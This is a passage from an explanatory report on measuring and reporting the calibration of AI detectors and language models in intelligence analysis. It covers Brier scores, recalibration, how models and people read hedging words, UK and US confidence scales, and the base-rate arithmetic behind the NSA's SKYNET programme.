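The measured error also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 100 alerts score 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and another 100 score 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero, although both groups' scores are off by 10 percentage points.

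The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

> Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The 500 alerts have a Brier score of 0.244, which would improve to 0.228 if the detector replaced every 0.9 with 0.7, since lower scores are better. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they actually believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The Brier score also improves when a detector gives correct alerts higher confidence than false ones. A detector that gave all 500 alerts a confidence of 0.64 would have an ECE of zero, because 64% of them are right, but it would be useless for deciding which to open first. Its Brier score would be 0.230, slightly worse than the corrected detector's 0.228.

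ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time. The paper treats these scores as a measure of calibration, but part of each score reflects how many questions the model got right.

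How much a model overstates its confidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on hard logic problems, but most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. In one task, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and had to guess the age at death. They put the chance that their guess was within one year at 34.2% on average, when the true probability was 9.6%. People show the same pattern. An agency that tests a model on easy cases, because those are the ones with known answers, may therefore conclude that the model is cautious and then use it on questions where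 it is overconfident.

### Recalibration

If the test shows that the model is right only 70% of the time when its score is 0.9, the simplest way to correct the scores, or recalibrate them, is with a lookup table that replaces 0.9 with 0.7. The tester should build the table from held-out data, meaning cases that weren't used to train the model, because a model usually does better on examples it has already seen. The tester should then check the table on another separate set of cases.

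Temperature scaling corrects the scores with a single number, T. The tester divides all the raw scores by T before applying softmax, and chooses the value of T that best fits the held-out results. In the earlier example, T = 2 turns raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 into 2, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "launcher" falls from 0.936 to 0.736. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw score to probability. Both methods need the raw scores, which many commercial vendors withhold, but a lookup table also works on stated confidence figures. A conformal procedure instead returns a set of labels, such as "launcher or truck", large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

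Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence scores without changing its top label, so it can't help if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages from their writing. For five of the six, confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. A unit that sent low-confidence answers to a human and trusted the rest would sometimes have done better with the opposite rule. Judging author age is an unusual task, and Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between confidence and accuracy across their question sets. But an analyst can't know which result applies without testing the model on the task at hand.

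Recalibration also fails when conditions change. Of the 200 alerts that scored 0.9 in the test, 140 were launchers and 60 were lookalikes. Suppose the agency uses the detector in a region with as many lookalikes but only a quarter as many launchers. The alerts scoring 0.9 would then include about 35 launchers and 60 lookalikes, so only about 37% would be correct, and the corrected score of 0.7 would be far too high. The scores would not reveal the problem, because each type of vehicle would look the same as before.

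The same problem arises with language models when the documents change. Sánchez also asked six models 41 questions about invented financial records, first with only the relevant documents and then with those documents mixed in among irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell for all six, by between 4 and 18 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell the most, from 85% to 68%. A correction fitted on the relevant documents alone would overstate its accuracy on the mixed set by about 18 points, unless the model's confidence scores also fell. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because some of Sánchez's results depend on how the automatic grader marked the answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a vendor's update can change a model's calibration as well as its answers.

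### Language models on cyber threat reports

Mezzi and colleagues ran one of the few calibration tests on something close to intelligence work. They used 350 public reports on hacking campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, while several earlier studies with good results had used single sentences or paragraphs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, all now well behind the best available. In the first task, each model read a report and extracted four kinds of fact. The table gives the range of results across the three models when the prompt contained no worked examples. It gives the calibration error only for GPT-4o, because the other two models did not expose the token probabilities needed to compute it.

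| Fact extracted | Precision | Recall | ECE, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.16 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.25 |
| Software vulnerability | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.28 |
| Attack method | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.13 |

Even the best models missed about a tenth of the vulnerabilities, and roughly three in ten of those they listed were wrong. An organisation that patched its software from such a list would waste effort and leave some vulnerabilities unpatched.

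In the second task, the models received a group's name and description and had to fill in a profile of it from memory. They gave the right country 70% to 78% of the time but recalled at most 17% of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited. Gemini and Mistral correctly identified the type of group, such as criminal or state-backed, 2% of the time. They had probably misunderstood the labels, because 2% is far worse than guessing and Gemini's score rose to 54% once the prompt included examples.

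To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues repeated each request ten times with the randomness setting at zero. Precision and recall varied by at most 2 percentage points on extraction and 6 points on profiles. Two points is a small variation in an average, though the paper treats these results as a serious weakness. The average could also hide larger problems, because a model that misses one vulnerability in one run and a different one in the next can have the same recall in both. An analyst would want to know how often the answer for the same report changed.

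Worked examples and further training had mixed effects. Training GPT-4o on 70% of the data cut its score on campaigns from 0.72 to 0.58 and raised its calibration error there from 0.25 to 0.48. The same training made Gemini much better on attack methods. These mixed results are a reason to repeat calibration tests after adapting a model.

The paper concludes that the models are overconfident. ECE alone can't show this because it doesn't distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low. The clearest case is the trained GPT-4o's recall of vulnerabilities from memory, where it got essentially nothing right, so its ECE of 0.91 must reflect overconfidence. However, some of the calibration figures are inconsistent. For attack methods recalled from memory, the paper gives the trained model a Brier score of 1.00, which under the usual formula means that every answer was wrong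 and given with full confidence. The ECE should then be about 1.00, but the paper reports 0.87. It may have used different definitions or different cases for the two measures, so the calibration numbers are best read as rough evidence of a large problem.

### Do hedges match internal confidence?

Most readers of a model's draft will see words such as "probably" but no score. A model might use "probably" differently from a person and still be informative, if it used the word for the same level of confidence every time. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences containing it, which they measured by agreement between repeated answers.

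The confidence level that each hedge corresponded to was fairly stable within one set of questions and less so between sets. For GPT-5, the value learned for a hedge differed from the model's internal confidence by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from another set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.08 and 0.12. An analyst who has learned what confidence level a model's "probably" corresponds to on shipping reports therefore can't assume the same level for reports on troop movements.

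Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across sets, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges at all seems more informative than which hedge it uses.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, are more optimistic. They used human ratings to convert hedges into numbers, then checked these against whether the answers were correct. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini's hedges had an ECE of 0.48. Telling the model to hedge when unsure cut this to 0.34, compared with 0.29 for stated confidence figures and 0.26 for repeated sampling. On two other question sets, repeated sampling was again the best calibrated, followed by the prompted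 hedges and then the stated figures. But on SimpleQA, the stated figures were better than repeated sampling at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the best method depends on whether an analyst needs a probability or a ranking of answers.

The two studies are compatible. Tao and colleagues tested whether hedges, as people read them, match the facts, while Liu and Cohan tested whether they match the model's own consistency. A prompt can bring hedges closer to the facts without making a given hedge mean the same thing everywhere.

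### How models and people read "likely"

A model with perfectly calibrated internal scores could still mislead readers who interpret its probability words differently from how it uses them. People vary in how they interpret these words, although they agree fairly well on some. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, cite a survey in which the median reading of "highly likely" was 90%, give or take 8 points.

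*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how GPT-4 and 123 people interpreted 17 expressions of uncertainty. Their interpretations differed significantly for 12 of the expressions, and their medians for "likely" were 15 points apart. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also moved by 40 points when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, which matters to anyone using a model to summarise foreign reporting.

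Newer models interpret probability words more like people do, but still tend to assign them higher probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models' interpretations of 11 expressions with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, against 37% for people. ICD 203's scale leaves out "possible", and these results are a good reason to keep it out of machine-written drafts. People's average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. If a model describes an attack as "unlikely", the reader may therefore assume a lower risk than the model would assign.

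Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and later asked what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B's differed by almost 28 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Even an error of 4.5 points can move a judgment from "likely" to "very likely". These tests presented the words without any subject matter, but earlier research described in the paper found that models give the same word a higher probability when they treat the statement it's attached to as true. A model summarising a source may therefore strengthen or weaken the source's "likely" depending on what the model learned in training.

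### When nobody has tested the score

Suppose a detector labels a vehicle "launcher" with a score of 0.87, and nobody has tested its calibration on this kind of imagery. The analyst can conclude that "launcher" scored higher than the model's other labels and that the detection passed whatever threshold the unit set, but not that there is an 87% chance the vehicle is a launcher or that analytic confidence in the finding is high. Published results for the same model on another task can suggest whether the score is too high or too low, but they can't replace a calibration test on this kind of imagery. If the task is hard, the score is more likely to be too high than too low.

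An untested score can still help analysts decide what to read first, as long as someone also samples the low-scoring items, but analysts shouldn't use it to decide what to throw away. Zhang and colleagues advise against using stated confidence for fine distinctions when nearly all the scores are 9 or 10 out of 10. Where internal scores are available, they suggest flagging answers that have high stated confidence but a low internal score.

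An analyst can often run a rough test with little work by drawing 50 outputs with scores around 0.9 at random from the current task and checking each against the original image or document. If 35 are right, the true share is probably between 56% and 81%, which is enough evidence not to read the score as a 90% chance of being right.

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that a government will break a ceasefire next year, and there is no record of similar forecasts by the model to check. The analyst can keep the figure on file so that someone can score it later. Until then, the likelihood in the assessment should come from the analyst's own reading of the evidence.

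## How should AI uncertainty be reported to a decision-maker?

Intelligence reaches a minister or general as a page or two of text, which they may have only a few minutes to read. The analyst has to express the remaining doubt in words they will understand correctly. American agencies found this hard even when humans did all the analysis.

### Confidence levels before AI

A National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI (2024), with information up to April 2019, called for serious thought about refining or replacing confidence levels. Most American agencies rated confidence as high, moderate or low, but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to source quality, and some also considered the number and kind of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the potential for deception. The same judgment could therefore get "moderate" from one agency and "low"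 from another. The 2007 version of ICD 203 had required analysts to state and explain a confidence level but didn't define the levels.

Senior officials also asked what it meant when an assessment put likelihood and confidence in one sentence. Analysts disagreed about how the two differed, because the same factors, such as the quality of the sources, affect both. In the paper's example of two imaginary countries, it is plausible to write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical to write with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, presumably because nobody should be that sure on such weak grounds.

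But an analyst doesn't always need good sources to judge an event extremely likely or unlikely. With no recent reporting, an analyst could still write that Sylvania will almost certainly not invade tomorrow, because invasions are rare on any given day. An agency that grades confidence mainly on sources would rate this judgment low confidence, while one that also considers how hard the question is might rate it high.

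The confusion between likelihood and confidence has a long history. In the 1950s, American analysts used "confidence" in its statistical sense, for the margin of error around a number such as Soviet factory output. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material, but later dropped the system. In 1984 an intelligence committee produced a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched likelihood phrases to probability ranges. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons stated confidence levels without explaining them. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to state likelihood and confidence separately in the President's Daily Brief and National Intelligence Council products. The 2015 version of ICD 203 adopted this separation, but agencies were still revising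 their guidance in December 2018.

The paper offered four options:

- **Reinforce** the levels with common definitions, after a trial that could end in dropping them.
- **Refine** the concept itself. Statisticians use formulas to get from data to a confidence level, and intelligence analysts had borrowed the label without the formulas.
- **Replace** the levels with some other way of conveying uncertainty.
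- **Do nothing.**

The paper asked its readers to choose. It argued that better guidance would probably not be enough, because the fault seemed to lie in the concept of confidence itself. Most products also appeared to default to "moderate", which gives a reader very little information. A model's "94% confidence" is therefore reported to people who already disagree about what confidence means.

### The British scales

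Britain has gone further in defining its terms. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out two frameworks, both run by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The Probability Yardstick covers likelihood:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
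| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British bands have gaps between them, unlike the American ones. An analyst who thinks the probability is 78% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely", and no term covers exactly 50%. The gaps do little harm when the analyst's estimate is rough.

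Analysts express uncertainty in words rather than numbers because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a number could look more precise than it is. This argument is weaker for AI because testing a detector produces quantitative data. But the detector's measured success rate describes its past alerts, and a judgment about a new alert should also reflect everything else the analyst knows about it.

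The second framework, the Analytical Confidence Rating, has three levels: high, moderate and low. Analysts choose the level using an evaluation tool with three categories. "Information Base" covers the sources, "Analytical Rigour" covers how analysts examined them, and "Complexity and Volatility" covers the subject itself, including how quickly the situation is changing. The rating comes with a written statement of the specific source and effect of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how confidence could be increased.

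The text doesn't mention AI, but its categories can cover it. A detector's output and test record could go under Information Base, and whether a person checked the image could go under Analytical Rigour. An adversary that changes its camouflage every month would fall under Complexity and Volatility.

### What senior officials made of AI findings

The British study introduced earlier examined how to tell senior readers about AI. Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security carried it out from June 2023 to January 2024. They reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government responded to a simulated crisis over election security. The evidence included outputs from a fictional but technically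 plausible classifier.

The officials questioned the classifier's findings much harder than is usual for other intelligence. A minority asked about its past use, test results and training. All were uncomfortable with a model that nobody could interpret, and wanted evidence from other sources that they could follow. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes, so they would have used its findings to open an investigation or direct further collection, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action.

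The exercise also exposed a problem with giving everyone the technical details. Officials who understood the technology led the conversation, and the others were shut out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." An interviewee thought a report had failed if its reader needed any skill to interpret it.

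This is useful evidence about what senior readers want, but it comes from one scenario and 16 people who knew that researchers were watching them, as the study acknowledges. The study describes no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source, so it can't measure how much of the scepticism was due to AI. The officials have probably become more familiar with AI since then, and the study predicted that demands for assurance would fall as that happened.

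### From many metrics to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose to reduce the technical detail in stages, which they call dimensionality reduction:

1. The analyst receives the model's technical metrics, such as error rates and its precision and recall at different thresholds, along with the origin of the model and its training data.
2. The analyst simplifies these into two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
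3. The analyst combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating for the model's outputs.
4. That rating helps the analyst choose a Probability Yardstick term and write the statement that accompanies the Analytical Confidence Rating.

The minister sees only the results of the last step. The intention is sensible, since assessments already reduce many doubts about human sources to a few standard words. But the text gives no formula for the second or third step, and each reduction discards information the analyst may need.

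Reducing the metrics to accuracy can make very different models look the same. Suppose two detectors each examine 1,000 images, of which 100 contain one launcher and 900 contain none:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| False alarms | 10 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 86% | 68% |

An analyst should prefer an alert from detector A when reporting a launcher, but should prefer B when reporting that a site has none, because A misses 40 launchers. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. The analyst should therefore report the error rate for the claim being made, not an average of both kinds of error.

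"Historic consistency" also needs a definition. It probably means how steady a model's performance has been over time, but a detector that mistakes the same crane for a launcher in every image is also consistent. If the analyst combines consistency and accuracy into one rating, an accurate but erratic model could get the same middling rating as a less accurate but steady one. An analyst can allow for a steady model that is wrong one time in five, but needs to check an erratic model's output each time. If the vendor replaced the model last week, the analyst has no history to rate.

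The last step risks counting the same weakness twice. Suppose an analyst responds to a detector's poor record by changing "highly likely" to "likely" and also lowering the confidence rating from moderate to low. A reader who sees "likely" with low confidence may then discount the finding again. The National Intelligence University paper calls likelihood and confidence "separate but not separable", and this scheme could make them even harder to separate.

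A better division would use the measured error rate to set the likelihood and the quality of that measurement to set the confidence. If a detector's alerts were right 70% of the time in a test of 1,000 on similar terrain, the analyst has good grounds for starting from a likelihood of about 70%. If they were right 14 times out of 20 on different terrain, 70% may still be the best available starting point, but the grounds for it are poor. The term "statistical confidence" should also be dropped, because it is too easy to confuse with analytic confidence, the model's own score and confidence intervals.

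A single rating is most dangerous when a model is used in conditions it wasn't tested in. Suppose a unit tests a detector on 900 desert images and 100 forest images. It gets 97% of the desert images right and 77% of the forest ones, or 95% overall. An analyst who reports on a forest site and sees only the overall figure will trust the detector far too much. If the site is under snow, the test provides no accuracy figure for those conditions. Lowering the rating to "moderate" because of the snow would still present a guess as a measurement. The rating should state the conditions it covers, and "not tested" should be a permitted value.

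The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June 2026 policy on AI in American national security, similarly distinguishes reliability from robustness. It defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A reader can't tell from a single rating that a detector may be reliable in the desert but not robust to snow.

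To recover some of the lost detail, Hughes and colleagues suggest keeping the main text readable for everyone, providing a technical annex on request, and having experts give a short briefing before major decisions. This works well for readers who know what to ask, but an official who doesn't know that snow can make a detector fail won't request the annex that explains it. If an untested condition could change the judgment, the analyst should therefore mention it in the main text.

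### When to mention AI at all

Analysts and researchers also disagree about when to tell the reader that AI was used. Hughes and colleagues don't think every use needs a label. If a model merely helped to corroborate a source, mentioning it could burden the reader for no benefit. A detailed account of a tool could also lead readers to give it too much weight and neglect the other evidence. The case for disclosure is strongest when an error in the AI output could invalidate the whole assessment.

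Participants in the study generally thought that most finished products need only state that AI was used, because the analyst had already taken its error rates into account. The senior officials in the exercise wanted more, and one of them could not have made a policy decision without a prior expert discussion and assurance about the model. Some of that assurance could come from outside the report, such as from the formal accreditation scheme that Hughes and colleagues propose. But accreditation would cover the model in general, and the reader of a report also needs to know how far a particular judgment depends on the model.

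The American directive on AI, ICD 505, bases disclosure on whether AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data, and ODNI doesn't define "substantially" there. This test concerns how much AI shaped the material, while the British discussion concerns how much the judgment depends on AI. The two can give opposite answers. For example, AI may translate the whole of a long transcript that the judgment doesn't use, or a detector may supply a single label on which the whole judgment rests.

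The British test is more useful to a decision-maker. The analyst assumes that the AI output is wrong and asks whether the likelihood, the confidence or the judgment would change. The analyst should tell the reader about a machine translation of the only intercepted call, because an error in it might change all three, but need not mention a spelling checker, whose errors would change none of them.

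When an analyst has used software to rank messages, a claim that "there is no reporting of troop movements" depends partly on messages ranked too low for anyone to open, so the reader should know that the software was used. It is easy to overlook because its role seems peripheral when an analyst uses it to find five relevant reports and then reads all five.

A bare statement that "AI was used in this assessment" is of little use to a decision-maker because it applies equally to a spelling checker and a detector. Readers may also judge the finding by whatever they last heard about AI, and Hughes and colleagues warn that a widely reported failure of one system may lead officials to disregard another. A useful disclosure describes the model's task in ordinary words and names who checked the result.

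An agency may have to keep secret that it has a certain detector. The analyst can still write that the judgment depends on one technical source whose reliability in these conditions is unknown, a warning the reader needs more than the name of the technology.

### Guidance since 2024

Hughes and colleagues asked PHIA for standard wording on AI's limitations and for a threshold at which to disclose its use. The UK government published its two current texts on analytic standards and uncertainty in March 2025, and neither mentions AI. Under the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), analysts should record any methods or techniques they use and "may" refer to them in the product, so telling the reader is optional. The government's page for the uncertainty guidance showed no update as of June 2026, though PHIA may have issued internal guidance.

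The United States has more rules, in its open-source standard and ICD 505, but their status is less settled. In March 2026, ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

In June the White House memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance". ICD 505 relies on the rescinded memorandum for its impact assessments and risk management, and it isn't clear whether "associated guidance" includes the directive itself. But ICD 505 is also based on the National Security Act and other authorities, and its disclosure rule doesn't refer to the rescinded memorandum. ODNI still listed the directive in July 2026, so the disclosure rule probably remains in force for now.

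The new memorandum has no rule of its own on telling readers about AI. It required officials to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, and agencies to update their own policies afterwards. Those updates would be a good place to define "substantially influenced".

### From a detector's alert to a finished judgment

An invented case shows how the pieces fit together. On 3 February a satellite photographs a snow-covered depot. A detector marks one vehicle as "launcher" with a score of 0.94. A hurried analyst might write:

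> AI analysis has confirmed with 94% confidence that a missile launcher is at the northern depot.

The 94% is the model's own score, but most readers will take it for the probability that the launcher is there, and some will take it for analytic confidence. "Confirmed" implies a second source, and there is none. The sentence has no date, although a launcher can drive away within the hour. The error may grow as others use the report. An American editor who converts 94% into words will write "very likely". A British editor may round it up to "almost certain", because 94% falls in a gap between terms on the British Yardstick.

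A careful analyst starts with the test record. In the unit's last test, 78% of alerts with scores around 0.94 were launchers (156 of 200, with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 83%). But the test used only images without snow, so the figure for this image could be well below 78%.

The analyst then asks an imagery specialist to look at the picture. The specialist sees a long vehicle under netting that could be a launcher or a mobile crane. In a phone call intercepted the day before and translated by a human linguist, an officer from a missile brigade arranges for "the long vehicles" to reach the depot. The call corroborates the detection because it doesn't depend on the detector, although a missile brigade may also own cranes.

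No formula combines these facts. The snow is a reason to go below 78%, and the call is a reason to go back up. The analyst settles on about 70%, which is "likely" on both the American and the British scales. Confidence is low because the judgment rests on one unclear image, a detector in untested conditions and an ambiguous call. Weighing the evidence and assessing confidence should stay with the analyst. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, lists assessing confidence among the central tasks of analysis.

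Since the American rules keep likelihood and confidence apart, the result needs more than one sentence:

> A missile launcher was likely at the northern depot on 3 February. We have low confidence in this judgment because image-recognition software picked out the vehicle in snow, where we have not tested it, and our imagery specialist could not rule out a crane. An intercepted call about "long vehicles" gives some support. A clear image of a crane arm would reverse the judgment, and missile support trucks nearby would strengthen it.

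The reader learns what the software did, who checked it and why its result is doubtful, without having to know what precision means. The last sentence may matter most to a minister, because it identifies something the minister can wait for or order. The minister can wait if another satellite pass is due tomorrow and nothing irreversible has to happen before then.

The annex should include the score of 0.94, the 156 correct alerts out of 200, the software version and the alert threshold. An expert can consult them, and a later reviewer can use them to reconstruct the judgment.

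Suppose a clear image on 9 February shows a crane arm on the same vehicle. The next report should state that the earlier judgment was wrong and what changed it, since both the American and British standards ask analysts to explain changes in their judgments. Someone should also add the alert to the detector's test record as a false positive, where it would be the first entry for snow.

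## How are error rates measured when the thing sought is rare?

The analyst in the depot example relied on a test in which 78% of a detector's high-scoring alerts were launchers. Like a recalibrated score, that figure holds only where launchers are about as common as they were in the test images. In the field they are usually much rarer. A satellite may photograph thousands of square kilometres containing only a handful of launchers. Similarly, very few phone owners are terrorists. When targets are that rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, and testers struggle to find enough real targets to measure how often it misses them.

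### Four outcomes and three rates

A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer for each image can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Launcher in the image | No launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct rejection |

Three rates follow from these counts:

> Recall = hits / (hits + misses)
>
> Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
>
> False positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

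The false positive rate is the share of images without a launcher that the detector wrongly flags. People often confuse it with the share of alerts that are wrong, which is one minus precision and can be far larger.

A vendor who claims a detector is "90% accurate" could mean that it finds 90% of launchers, that 90% of its alerts are right, or that it sorts 90% of images correctly. The last is the usual technical meaning of accuracy and the least informative when targets are rare. If one image in a hundred shows a launcher, software that never raises an alert is 99% accurate by this measure, even though it finds no launchers.

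Two detectors with the same accuracy can also make very different errors, as detectors A and B did. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that no single number can fully describe a yes-or-no classifier. Developers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Any such combination contains a judgment about whether misses or false alarms matter more, and the judgment in F1 is hard to connect to real consequences.

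### A hundred launchers in a million tiles

Suppose an agency cuts a region's satellite imagery into a million tiles, and 100 of them contain a launcher. Its launcher detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are right, so precision is about 0.9%. The detector makes few mistakes per empty tile, but there are almost ten thousand empty tiles for every launcher. If b is the base rate, meaning the share of tiles with a launcher, then:

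> Precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

Better recall would barely help here, because even a detector that found all 100 launchers would have a precision of only 1.0%. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 47%.

The detector is still useful, since it reduces a million tiles to about ten thousand and keeps nine out of ten launchers. But an analyst who reports a launcher based on a single alert will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

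A test can easily overstate the precision a detector will have in the field. Testers usually collect about as many images with launchers as without, because a realistic mix would contain almost no launchers. On 500 tiles with launchers and 500 without, the same detector would score 450 hits and 5 false alarms, a precision of 99%. If the images are similar, recall and the false positive rate carry over from such a test to the field. Precision falls when launchers are rarer, so an analyst who sees a precision figure should ask how common the target was in the test.

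### When a second check helps

An alert multiplies the odds that a tile contains a launcher by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 in this example. The odds therefore rise from 1:9,999 to 90:9,999. If an independent check with the same error rates also flags the tile, the odds rise another 90-fold to 8,100:9,999, a probability of about 45%.

The second check passes 81 of the 90 launcher tiles and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. It rejects nine real launchers, so a unit that requires both checks to agree misses 19 instead of 10.

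The jump from 0.9% to 45% assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, meaning that the second check is no more likely to fail on the empty tiles that the first one wrongly flagged than on any other empty tile. This is often untrue. If one detector misidentifies a crane as a launcher, another trained on the same photographs probably will too. Suppose the second detector passes 95% of the launchers that the first one found, but also half of the first one's false alarms. About 86 launchers and 5,000 false alarms remain, so the probability that a flagged tile contains a launcher is only 1.7%.

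A human specialist who looks at the same blurred image isn't fully independent either, particularly if the software has already drawn a box around the vehicle. An intercepted call, like the one in the depot example, usually adds more information. Units can measure the dependence between two detectors by collecting the first one's false alarms and counting how many the second repeats. The second detector's false positive rate on its own general test doesn't measure this dependence.

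### The NSA's search for couriers

The best public example of this arithmetic in intelligence work comes from NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked. They describe SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the slides, dated June 2012. The analysts wanted to scan about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers, and find those whose owners behaved like known couriers. They used 80 measures of behaviour, including travel.

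The NSA had seven known courier phones for training, each identified by a phone number and a SIM identity. The analysts left out one phone at a time, trained a model on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the one left out. They assumed that randomly drawn Pakistani phones did not belong to couriers. The main model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Later, the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier".

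| Method | False positive rate when missing half the couriers | Mean reciprocal rank | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 expected |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 |
| Random forest, extra examples | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 |

On 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% gives 99,000 false alarms, a figure that Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also reached. The lower rate gives 4,400. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, and perhaps nobody inside did, so precision can only be calculated for assumed numbers:

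| Assumed courier phones | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

These figures are uncertain because they rest on so few cases. The slides list 100,000 test phones, so a rate of 0.008% means about eight false alarms. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0035% to 0.016%, or between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms on the full set. The miss rate is much less certain. If the model had found four of seven couriers, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 18% to 90%. The seven phones may also have belonged to fewer than seven people. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise said that such a small training set risked overly optimistic results.

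Treating random phones as innocent is less of a problem. If there were 1,000 courier phones among 55 million, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two. If the model flagged either one, the test would wrongly count it as a false alarm.

The extra training examples cut the false positive rate by a factor of more than 20, but the mean reciprocal rank got worse. This measure is the average of 1/rank for the known couriers, so it depends mostly on those near the top. If it covers the seven phones, a value of 1/14 could mean that one courier ranked second and the other six ranked thousands of places lower. An agency that wanted to read only the top few names might therefore have preferred the earlier model.

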